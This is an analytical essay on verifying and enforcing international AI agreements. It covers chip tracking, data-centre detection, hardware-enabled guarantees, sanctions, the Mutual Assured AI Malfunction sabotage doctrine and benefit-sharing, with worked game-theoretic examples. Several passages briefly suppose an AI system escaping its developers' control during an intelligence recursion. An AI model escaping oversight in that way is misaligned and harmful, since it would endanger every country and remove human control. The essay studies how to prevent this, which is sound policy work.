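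If spies and satellites provide only a 40% chance of detecting a breach in time, the monitor needs inspectors on the ground. But if what the inspectors learned raised the monitor's own payoff from conflict from 4 to more than about 4.6, no agreement would be possible, because the two states' alternatives would together be worth more than the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off, two states can always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. Their result assumes that inspectors can detect cheating as reliably as they need to if the host lets them go everywhere. This is plausible for large weapons programmes, but it may not be for AI research on a handful of chips.

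Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but could not convince the United States that it had. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to his Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the visits that most endangered him, and senior American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

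Other scholars have argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had stopped its weapons programs. Coe and Vaynman reply that an American-led survey group established the facts after the 2003 invasion. The reply is weak because the group worked in an occupied country. Its findings show that enough access would have settled the question, but no government still in power would have granted that much.

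The trade-off can also be mild. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles, American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. The final treaty required much less intrusive inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

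AI agreements are hard to verify because the same chips can serve a chatbot, a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency. Harack and colleagues note that a list of chip locations would help inspectors but would also help an attacker choose targets. They advise governments to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that future inspections would reveal less about those sites.

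### Counting chips and finding data centres

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) lists what governments would need to know to check an AI agreement: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI systems can do. The chips' location is the easiest of these to find out.

The supply chain for new AI chips depends on very few companies, including TSMC, ASML and three makers of high-bandwidth memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of eight proposals written for the Existential Risk Observatory, concludes that inspectors could follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could stop production if tracking failed. It considers only technical feasibility, not whether governments would agree. The Taiwanese government, for example, might object to foreign inspectors in TSMC's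 factories.

Tracking would catch the diversion of new chips but miss chips already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Those chips, about 5% of the total, would be enough for several very large data centres. The accounting is still worth doing because the supply is finite, so each chip a government can show to inspectors reduces the number it could be hiding.

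Verification also requires finding undeclared data centres. Their size is usually measured against the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually identify it by its cooling equipment. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. A data centre with 1,000 H100s looks much like an ordinary commercial building, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

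These figures assume the owner is not trying to hide. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They also caution that the 10,000 figure comes from one piece of public research and that intelligence agencies may do better.

For the largest sites, this layer works now and needs no permission from the other side. Those sites resemble the battleships of the 1920s, which the great powers agreed to limit without inspections. Coe and Vaynman explain that a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so rivals would hear of a breach in time to respond. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts gives similar warning during construction, though a small one may give none.

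### Checking what the chips compute

Finding a data centre does not reveal whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Harack and colleagues doubt that spies or hackers could learn this reliably about every data centre a rival owns, so the rival has to help. The difficulty is letting the rival prove it followed the rules without handing over its software and data.

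Their solution starts with a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint of a larger file. While the data centre runs, trusted hardware records commitments to its code and data. Later the owner sends the files to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together. The neutral centre checks that the files match the commitments, runs the other side's secret tests on them, and releases only the verdict.

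There are two ways to record the commitments. One is to use the "confidential computing" features that some leading AI chips already have, which can confirm what program a chip is running. The other is to put new devices in the network cables. These devices are much simpler than AI chips, so both sides can inspect them more easily. Harack and colleagues think governments could design and install them in as little as several months. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that tools like these could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies, which would remove much of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

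None of these methods is ready yet. In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. A year later Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for monitored sites as unfinished.

Governments today have much cruder options. They could station inspectors and cameras in declared data centres and switch off any chips whose use they could not check. An agreement to turn chips off would be far easier to verify than one that allows some uses and forbids others, but it would cost the owners much more.

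Even a perfect check on a declared site would miss work done elsewhere, and it might not establish what an AI system can do. A government can prove that its system has a dangerous ability by demonstrating it, but has no equally simple way to prove that the ability is absent. Rules for AI in weapons are even harder to verify, because the devices move around and armies will not open them to rivals. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of such rules even after five years.

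### Guarantees built into the chip

A more ambitious idea is to build the rules into the hardware. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, examines "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Each AI chip would come with a second processor, sealed in an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. This processor could report what the chip had done, or block work that broke an agreed rule.

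Such chips would detect or block violations wherever they were, but the system would not cover older chips without the processor. It could also fail if someone found a flaw in the design or corrupted the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one finished device in every thousand. Inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one corrupted device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100. Small-scale cheating would usually escape this test, so they also recommend several others.

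On-chip verification does not work yet. Companies already sell chips with security features, but Aarne and Petrie consider most of these features too weak for agreements between hostile states. Harack and colleagues write that chips with new built-in features would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's supply.

Aarne and Petrie include a simple model of when an agreement based on these chips would be stable. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each of two powers, and winning a race is worth U. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first power to defect would win a race that avoids one, the agreement is stable when

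U × (1 − d) × w < 1.

With U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, chosen as reasonable values, the agreement holds as long as w is below 0.74. Fast detection keeps w close to one half because the other side starts racing almost as soon as the cheater does. A slow response lets the cheater build a lead, which raises w.

The result is sensitive to how much a power wants to win. At U = 2, w must be below 0.56 for the agreement to be stable, which leaves little room for delay in detecting a breach. If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, the agreement is stable even when a cheat is certain to win the race. Aarne and Petrie put this risk threshold at 1/U, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/U, which is one third when U is 1.5.

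Treating defeat as equal to catastrophe also makes the agreement look safer than it is, as the paper acknowledges, because most governments would rather lose to a rival than perish. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on w in the paper's main example falls from 0.74 to 0.68.

If chips only report violations, both powers keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, and a breach could set off a sudden race. If chips prevent violations, ordinary cheating becomes impossible, but a power that finds a way around the rules can race while its rival's chips are still restricted, which raises w at the worst moment. Aarne and Petrie think this prospect might make states reluctant to accept any built-in rules.

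### Whistle-blowers and spies

People can reveal breaches that satellites and chips cannot detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research, including whistle-blower rewards, searches and interviews. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for reporting secret AI projects, with asylum for the informant's family.

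Governments could introduce rewards quickly, and their intelligence agencies already watch foreign AI companies. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills that matter, which is a manageable number to watch. Polygraphs and short-notice inspections are less promising. Polygraphs are unreliable, and no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand an inspection at short notice.

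Nobody knows when an informant will come forward. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995, following a family quarrel. The discovery was valuable, but a four-year delay in detecting a breach of an AI agreement could be far too long.

Informants may also become scarcer. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project might then need only a few people, so fewer could reveal it. But governments could monitor the AI systems doing this research much more closely than human researchers, without violating anyone's privacy.

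### When a breach needs fewer chips

All the checks on hardware become weaker as algorithms improve, because the same capability then takes fewer chips. Suppose the number needed halves every year. A system that takes 100,000 H100s today would take 10,000 in a little over three years, and 10,000 is about the smallest number that satellites can reliably find. In less than seven years it would take 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden data centres will fail before the other checks do. Inspectors can still watch each chip they know about, however few chips a breach requires.

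Research on algorithms is even harder to detect. Scher cites a study of the methods behind two leading models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them properly takes more chips, which makes the project easier to detect.

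An agreement could survive some small breaches if the cheat gained little before the others noticed. If a small secret project raised the temptation payoff only from 3 to 3.5, the table of tolerable lags shows that it could stay hidden for 15 periods without making cheating worthwhile. Better algorithms would weaken the agreement by making such a project both harder to find and more valuable. If the payoff rose to 5, the tolerable lag would fall to six periods. A fixed cap on computing power therefore gives less protection every year, which is why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would restrict research as well as chips.

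### When information makes things worse

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that, among states with no agreement to protect, information can either calm a race or intensify it. Under an agreement, information can do harm in a different way, as Aarne and Petrie's model can illustrate.

Suppose one of two powers is ahead, but neither knows which. The leader would have an 80% chance of winning if it defected first, and the laggard 50%. Each power therefore puts its own chance at 65%, below the 74% above which defection pays, and both keep the agreement. Then inspections reveal who is ahead. The leader now expects a payoff of 1.08 from defecting and 1 from cooperating, so it leaves the agreement.

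The opposite can happen too. If both powers wrongly believe they are ahead, each has a reason to defect until inspections show they are evenly matched. Information about strength can therefore help or harm an agreement, depending on what the powers believed before.

Information about compliance is much more likely to help, but it doesn't always. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of mutual distrust, somewhat faster detection tempted each side to wait for the other to stop first. The best system would quickly report whether each side has kept the rules and disclose nothing else. The neutral data centre is meant to do this, so it could protect an agreement as well as military secrets. Counting chips necessarily discloses more, because the number of chips a power owns is also a measure of its strength.

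### Inspectors that several powers would trust

Two powers can inspect each other, but if five powers each insist on inspecting the other four, there are 20 sets of inspections to arrange, and every host exposes its secrets to four rivals. A shared inspectorate would reduce the number of sets to five, but all the powers would have to trust it. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state might not, because the inspectors could favour one side by keeping quiet about what they find, or a rival's spies could join them, as happened in Iraq. If each power independently had a 90% chance of accepting a proposed inspectorate, there would be an 81% chance that two powers both accept it, but only a 59% chance that all five do.

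When two blocs that distrust each other share hardware, each may worry that the other has hidden a flaw in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor, and that the chip should lock if the two processors disagree. Neither bloc could then cheat through a flaw hidden in its own processor. The arrangement works best with two blocs, and any country outside them has to trust them not to collude.

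Control over updates is also a problem, because the rules in the chips might expire unless the powers renewed them. If any one of three powers could renew the old rules alone, it could secretly keep using them after all three had agreed to stricter ones. If renewal required two powers, two of them could threaten to shut down the third's chips by refusing to renew its rules.

More powers also mean more false alarms. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model, but note that agreements become harder to sustain as they become more likely, because states may punish one that complied. If each power has a 5% chance a year of wrongly appearing to cheat, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% a year with two powers and 23% with five. Under the grim trigger, a single false alarm would end the agreement permanently. The powers would need time to investigate before they responded,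 but a state that really was cheating would gain from every month of delay.

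## Enforcement: withdrawal, sanctions and threats of sabotage

When a power discovers that another has broken an agreement, it can stop complying too, penalize the violator, or try to disable the forbidden project. All three responses also harm the power that uses them, so a power considering cheating will ask whether the others would follow through.

### Leaving the agreement in return

A power can withdraw without the approval of a court, an agency or an ally. The grim trigger relies on the threat of permanent withdrawal after a breach, but carrying out that threat ends the benefits of restraint for everyone. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, continued restraint is worth 30 to each power and an endless race is worth 10. The wronged power therefore gives up 20 to punish a breach that gained the cheat an extra 2.

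A temporary withdrawal can deter cheating with much smaller losses. Suppose both powers race for a fixed time after a breach and then return to restraint. The cheater gains 2 in the period of the breach and loses 2 in each period of racing. Two periods of racing are enough to deter this, since they bring a discounted loss of 3.42. If the temptation payoff is 9 instead of 5, four periods are needed. If the payoff is still 5 but the breach stays hidden for three periods, five are needed. A short withdrawal also makes a false alarm less damaging, because the agreement survives it.

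This assumes that the powers can race for a while and then stop with no lasting effects. With AI, they would keep whatever they had built while racing, and they might cause a disaster. If a period of racing carries a 5% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all later payoffs, the loss from the last period of punishment rises from 2 to about 3.4. The cheat would lose more too, so the threat is more frightening, but it is also harder to believe because carrying it out would hurt the punishers more.

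Withdrawing from a treaty may not end another party's violation. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States left the treaty in 2019, but Russia kept the missile.

### Cutting off the chips

When several powers share an agreement, withdrawing from it hurts the members that kept the rules as well as the one that broke them. Sanctions can target the violator alone, most obviously by denying it advanced chips. The United States has the most control over this supply because its export rules cover many foreign-made chips and chipmaking machines that depend on American technology, though it still needs its allies' help.

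China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, though it has no similar control over American access to chips. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced broad new controls on rare earths. In November, after each had shown that it could hurt the other, both governments suspended their measures for a year. A power that expects such retaliation may hesitate to punish a real breach of an agreement.

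A threat to cut off chips also works only against a power that is receiving them. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, even though there is no AI agreement for China to break. To enforce one with chips, it would have to sell them while China complied and stop if China cheated. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, instead recommends closing gaps in the chip controls and strengthening those on chipmaking equipment. It wants to extend the American lead to give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research. Tighter controls could help in negotiations, since Washington could offer to relax them, but they leave it with fewer sales to cut off later.

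The threat to cut off chips also weakens as the target builds its own supply. Suppose a power would gain 1.5 a year by breaching the agreement and lose 3 if it were cut off from imported chips. If domestic production reduces that loss by a fifth each year, it falls to 1.54 after three years and 1.23 after four, at which point the threat no longer deters a breach, even though the agreement hasn't changed. Carrying out the threat, or making it often, gives the target more reason to invest in its own chips.

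Sales can also resume for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for Nvidia to sell the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%. By then Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying the H20, which helped Chinese chipmakers. The threat of a cut-off is less effective because the seller wants the income and the buyer wants to stop relying on foreign chips.

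Sanctions might work better against companies. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, to distinguish military from civilian AI. Companies would comply to win government contracts at higher prices and to avoid exclusion from lucrative markets. These incentives are strong for a company acting on its own, but much weaker if its government has ordered the breach and will cover the losses.

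### Who does the punishing

Powers can also free-ride on punishment. If one power bears the burden of making a cheater comply, all the others benefit, so each would rather leave the job to another. Social scientists call this second-order free-riding.

Suppose one punisher is enough to make a cheat comply again, the return to compliance raises each other power's payoff by 1, and punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff by 0.6. In an agreement between two powers, the wronged one punishes, because nobody else will. With more powers, the wronged ones face a volunteer's dilemma. If they can't coordinate and each punishes with the same probability, the chance that nobody punishes is 36% in an agreement of three powers and 51% in an agreement of five.

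The problem is worse when a sanction needs many participants, because those who stay out can profit from it. After Western governments restricted trade with Russia in 2022, India and China bought large amounts of Russian oil at a discount. Any supplier that ignored a chip embargo could make similar profits.

The powers could agree in advance on who must act and how to share the resulting loss. If the four innocent members of a five-power agreement split the 0.6 equally, each loses only 0.15. They could also penalise members that refuse to contribute, but someone would have to bear the loss from imposing that penalty too.

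A better solution is a punishment that benefits the punisher. If every power deposits money at the start and the others divide the deposit of any power that cheats, each of them gains by enforcing the rule. Tariffs also bring in some revenue, whereas an embargo on chips loses it. But these gains give members a reason to claim breaches that didn't happen, so someone who gets no share would have to decide whether a breach occurred.

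### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage would stop a forbidden project directly, without requiring the punisher to race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a theory of deterrence based on sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

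They argue that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could develop and field new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. Rivals could not rely on its promises of peaceful use. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by American promises.

The most plausible route to such a monopoly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely without people. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming. The developers might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would threaten every other country, including their allies. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

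The argument also requires that rival states be able to stop a threatening project. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to build underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of the best chips is easy to disrupt. A developer could protect itself better, but only by spending time and money that it needs to stay competitive. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will act to disable threatening projects, and that a state which expects this will hesitate to bid for dominance.

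The escalation ladder starts with spying on a rival's AI programme, then moves to covert interference with its work, open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. The early steps are supposed to warn the rival and leave it time to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect some form of deterrence through threats of sabotage to arise without any agreement, and want governments to make it more stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals became alarmed. They would also exchange information and allow inspections, which would help them distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that serves consumers. The more stable versions of this arrangement include verification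 and enforcement.

The wider strategy also calls for chip controls, but mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. It relies on sabotage to restrain other great powers.

### Would the threat work?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published the same month, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat was credible or would deter anyone, and thought it could make war more likely. Wildeford and Delaney built on that critique in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence in detail.

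Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI sabotage lacks several features of nuclear deterrence and may lack others. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive to strike back, and they would very probably get through. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong comparison because MAIM works by prevention. A state disrupts a project that looks dangerous without waiting to be attacked, so the state doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike. The victim also doesn't have to know who sabotaged it, since a developer may hold back because it expects to lose the project. They compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

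The reply shows that sabotage could deter without meeting the conditions for nuclear deterrence. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the leading AI powers have them. Mazarr also objects that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace then depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which left neither with a good reason to strike first, but MAIM gives both a standing reason to do so.

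Rehman and colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this objection by arguing that disabling only the few largest data centres, or the supply of chips, might be enough to slow an AI project.

Hendrycks and Khoja have less to say about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite such warnings as proof that vague threats can deter, noting that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But the same threat could also protect an American data centre from sabotage, so the example supports their critics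 at least as much as it supports them.

The threat of sabotage may not deter a state from developing superintelligence. Rehman and colleagues observed that a state loses about as much by stopping its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well carry on. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to the state that builds it, and sabotage would stop nine attempts in ten. If a failed attempt leaves the state no worse off than stopping, carrying on is still worth 1 on average, compared with 0 for stopping.

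The objection is weaker for a state that has not started. If the data centres would cost 2 to build, a new attempt is worth −1, so the state does better not to start. If sabotage worked only seven times in ten, the attempt would be worth 1. Rehman and colleagues also note that a state which reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent it, so a threat of sabotage may encourage the state to hurry.

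Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose safer methods than a recursion if those were less likely to provoke an attack. This is a reasonable defence, but slowing a rival or steering it towards safer methods achieves much less than halting it.

**What would trigger an attack?** AI advances in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step China should treat as grounds for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without people. They also argue that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. Their proposal answers the charge that MAIM has no red lines, and the recursion would be a much clearer warning than "AGI". But rivals could still disagree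 about whether someone had crossed the line. A company could, for example, leave a few people nominally in charge and claim that it had not crossed it.

**Could rivals detect a bid for dominance in time?** Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much to better algorithms. A state could therefore miss a breakthrough, or wrongly conclude that a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service was seeking dominance. Watching many laboratories at once would stretch any intelligence agency, and spies sent to monitor a project could also steal its results.

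Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose one large project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and an intelligence agency recognises 90% of the real bids but mistakes 10% of the harmless projects for bids. If a government attacked at every alarm, about 68% of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

Arnold also worries that a breakthrough could come too quickly for rivals to understand it in time, and that each side might attack early because it expected the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a doctrine that calls for sabotage on warning makes each mistake more harmful. The reply does least to answer the objections about observability and the risk of retaliation.

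Both problems would be smaller under a treaty. The parties could define a breach in advance and share the evidence. A state that had agreed to the rules would also find it harder to treat a response as unprovoked aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would accept a halt only if they could both detect violations and stop them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 9, a 60% chance that sabotage cut the cheater's payoff to 1 would lower the expected temptation payoff to 4.2 and the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation from 0.75 to 0.375. Sabotage is therefore more promising as a last resort against a proven breach than as a substitute for an agreement.

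### Sabotage with more than two powers

Most of this debate concerns the United States and China, but with more powers, a victim of sabotage has more suspects. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's coding style and methods, which would make it easier to plant false evidence. If a victim identifies the attacker correctly 70% of the time and always retaliates, three in ten of its responses hit an innocent power, which may then retaliate. Sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who is responsible, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but the uncertainty makes it much harder to stop a conflict after the first attack.

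A third power may also gain when two others disable each other's programmes. Suppose three powers have AI capabilities of 10, 8 and 5. If the first two each lose half of theirs, they fall to 5 and 4, and the third is now level with the first. The third power therefore has a reason to exaggerate what it knows about either programme, or to attack one of them and make it look like the work of the other power.

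A puzzle popularised by the mathematics writer Martin Gardner illustrates this advantage. Three duellists, who hit their target 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, draw lots for the order and take turns firing until one is left. The two best shots aim at each other, and the worst shot should fire into the air until one of the other two is dead. The worst shot then survives 52% of the time, the best 30% and the second-best 18%. If the two strongest AI powers recognise that fighting each other could favour a weaker rival, they have another reason to settle their dispute before either attacks.

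More powers also mean more governments that might attack by mistake. If four rivals watch a harmless project and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a threat, the chance that at least one does so is 34%, compared with 10% for a single rival. A frightened government can attack alone, even though too few governments may volunteer to punish a known cheat.

A coalition could reduce these errors by requiring two governments to agree before anyone acts. With the figures from the intelligence example, and if the two agencies err independently, the share of alarms that are correct rises from 32% to 81%. However, the two agencies would both recognise only 81% of real bids, while one agency alone recognises 90%. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because allied agencies often share sources and therefore make the same mistakes.

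Coalitions can also make retaliation less attractive, since the developer would have to confront several powers at once. Even some of the developer's allies might join, because a loss of control would endanger everyone. But countries that have fallen behind have a reason to call any lead dangerous, whatever the leader is building. The leader can try to split the coalition by offering one member access to its models.

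### Riding out the danger

RAND researchers have since developed an alternative based on resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) starts from the danger of an all-out race in which states expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals field them. The strategy is inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

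In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, who also co-wrote the original RAND critique, distinguishes three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects. A state can protect the projects, threaten to retaliate, or offer rewards such as shared technology. Retaliation is a weak deterrent against covert attacks because the victim may not know whom to punish. Protection works whoever the attacker is, so rideout, which relies on protection, is better suited than MAIM to a world with several powers.

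The two strategies differ most over whether AI projects should be protected from attack. Under MAIM, projects should remain vulnerable. If a rival hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as confirmation of hostile intentions. In the rideout strategy, resilience keeps the peace by making an attack less useful. Which strategy is right depends largely on how quickly a lead could become decisive. If AI improves gradually, a resilient state has time to respond to each new weapon. If recursive self-improvement could produce AI that overwhelms every defence within months, rivals might see a heavily protected data centre as a reason to attack before it was finished.

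Resilience can also support an agreement by reducing the harm a power suffers if its rival cheats. If better defences raise the payoff for holding back alone in the first assurance game from 0 to 0.5, a power needs to be only 33% confident that its rival will hold back, down from 50%. A power also gains less by cheating a well-defended rival, so the agreement can survive even if cheating takes longer to detect.

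Defences that protect a power from attack also protect it from punishment for breaking an agreement. Once its data centres are safe from sabotage and its chip supply is safe from an embargo, the other powers can threaten it with little except their own withdrawal from the agreement. Defences built against foreign armies would also be much less effective against a superintelligence that had escaped its developers' control, so a government that feared such an escape would still need to give its rivals a reason to slow down.

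## Sharing the benefits to keep powers in an agreement

Benefits for staying in an agreement, like penalties for leaving, give a power a reason to stay. Benefits can influence even a power whose data centres and chip supply are safe from its rivals. But others have to provide the money, technology or votes, and they may later decide that the agreement is no longer worth what they contribute.

### What each power has to get

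A power stays in an agreement only if its share is worth at least what it expects to get outside it. Economists call this the participation condition. Suppose three powers expect to get 50, 25 and 10 from a race, or 85 in total. An agreement would produce 120, because it avoids duplicated work and reduces the risk of disaster.

| Power | Expected from a race | Equal shares | Equal shares, then B and C each pay A 6 | Unequal shares |
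|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 52 | 60 |
| B | 25 | 40 | 34 | 35 |
| C | 10 | 40 | 34 | 25 |

With equal shares, A gets 10 less than it expects from racing, so it leaves the agreement. B and C can keep A in by each giving it 6, and both still do better than in a race. The powers could instead write unequal shares into the treaty.

The condition applies to groups as well. Suppose A and B could make a separate deal worth 90 in total. After the transfers they have 86 between them, so they would do better to drop C. The unequal shares in the last column give them 95, so they stay in the agreement.

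Sometimes no division of the benefits can keep all three powers in the agreement. The figures for a race apply only if the agreement collapses when anyone leaves. If the other two kept holding back, a power that left could free-ride on their restraint. If this raised the three outside payoffs to 65, 40 and 25, they would total 130, which is more than the agreement produces. A penalty of 4 on any power that left would reduce the total to 118, and some division would again satisfy all three. Sharing therefore works better alongside penalties than as a substitute for them.

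Outside payoffs also change. If A's lead grew until A expected 70 from a race, the three would still gain from an agreement, but A would no longer accept 60. B and C would have to offer more, and they might doubt that this would be A's last demand.

### Why patient powers haggle harder

The agreement in the example creates a surplus of 35 over a race, which the powers could divide in many ways. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models this choice as a bargaining stage before a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two states bargain over which deal to adopt, and each can hold out in the hope that the other gives in. Once they agree, each decides whether to keep the deal.

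A long future makes a breach less tempting, but it also gives each state more reason to hold out for better terms, because the states will live with those terms for longer.

Suppose cooperation produces a benefit of 1 a year and the only possible deals split it 90–10 or 10–90. Each state loses 1 a year without an agreement, and a state that cheats gets 2 a year until the other side notices. Fearon's formulas give the following results for the equilibrium with the longest delays.

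| Yearly discount rate | Longest detection lag at which the deal holds | Average delay before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 5% | 9.1 years | 7.3 years |
| 2% | 22.8 years | 18.2 years |

Lopsided deals are also easier to break, because the state with the smaller share has less to lose. At a discount rate of 10%, an equal split would survive a detection lag of 6.9 years, compared with 4.6 years for the 90–10 split. A state that would suffer more without an agreement will accept worse terms.

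The delays are not inevitable. With possible deals of 60–40 and 40–60, the average delay at a 10% discount rate would be about eight months. With the original deals, it would be about nine months if each state lost 5 instead of 1 for each year without an agreement. Fearon also acknowledges that when states can propose compromises between the two extremes, it is unclear from bargaining theory whether patience causes delay.

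The division of wealth from transformative AI could matter for generations, so governments have reason to bargain hard over it. But a race would continue while they negotiated, so they would also have a reason to hurry, unlike the patient states in the table. Fearon finds that states settle sooner when an agreement will matter for only a short time, which favours temporary terms. He also observes that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect to collapse. Long, bitter talks about shares might therefore suggest that the powers think the agreement could last.

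### The windfall clause

A government or company may be more willing to promise a share of its gains before it knows whether it will have any. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies bind themselves in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. In a longer report of the same name, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest treating profits as a windfall once they reach about 1% of world output, with small payments starting below that level. Their illustrative schedule works like an income tax, with higher rates on higher bands of profit.

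| Slice of yearly profit, as a share of world output | Part of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of the profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, or about $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

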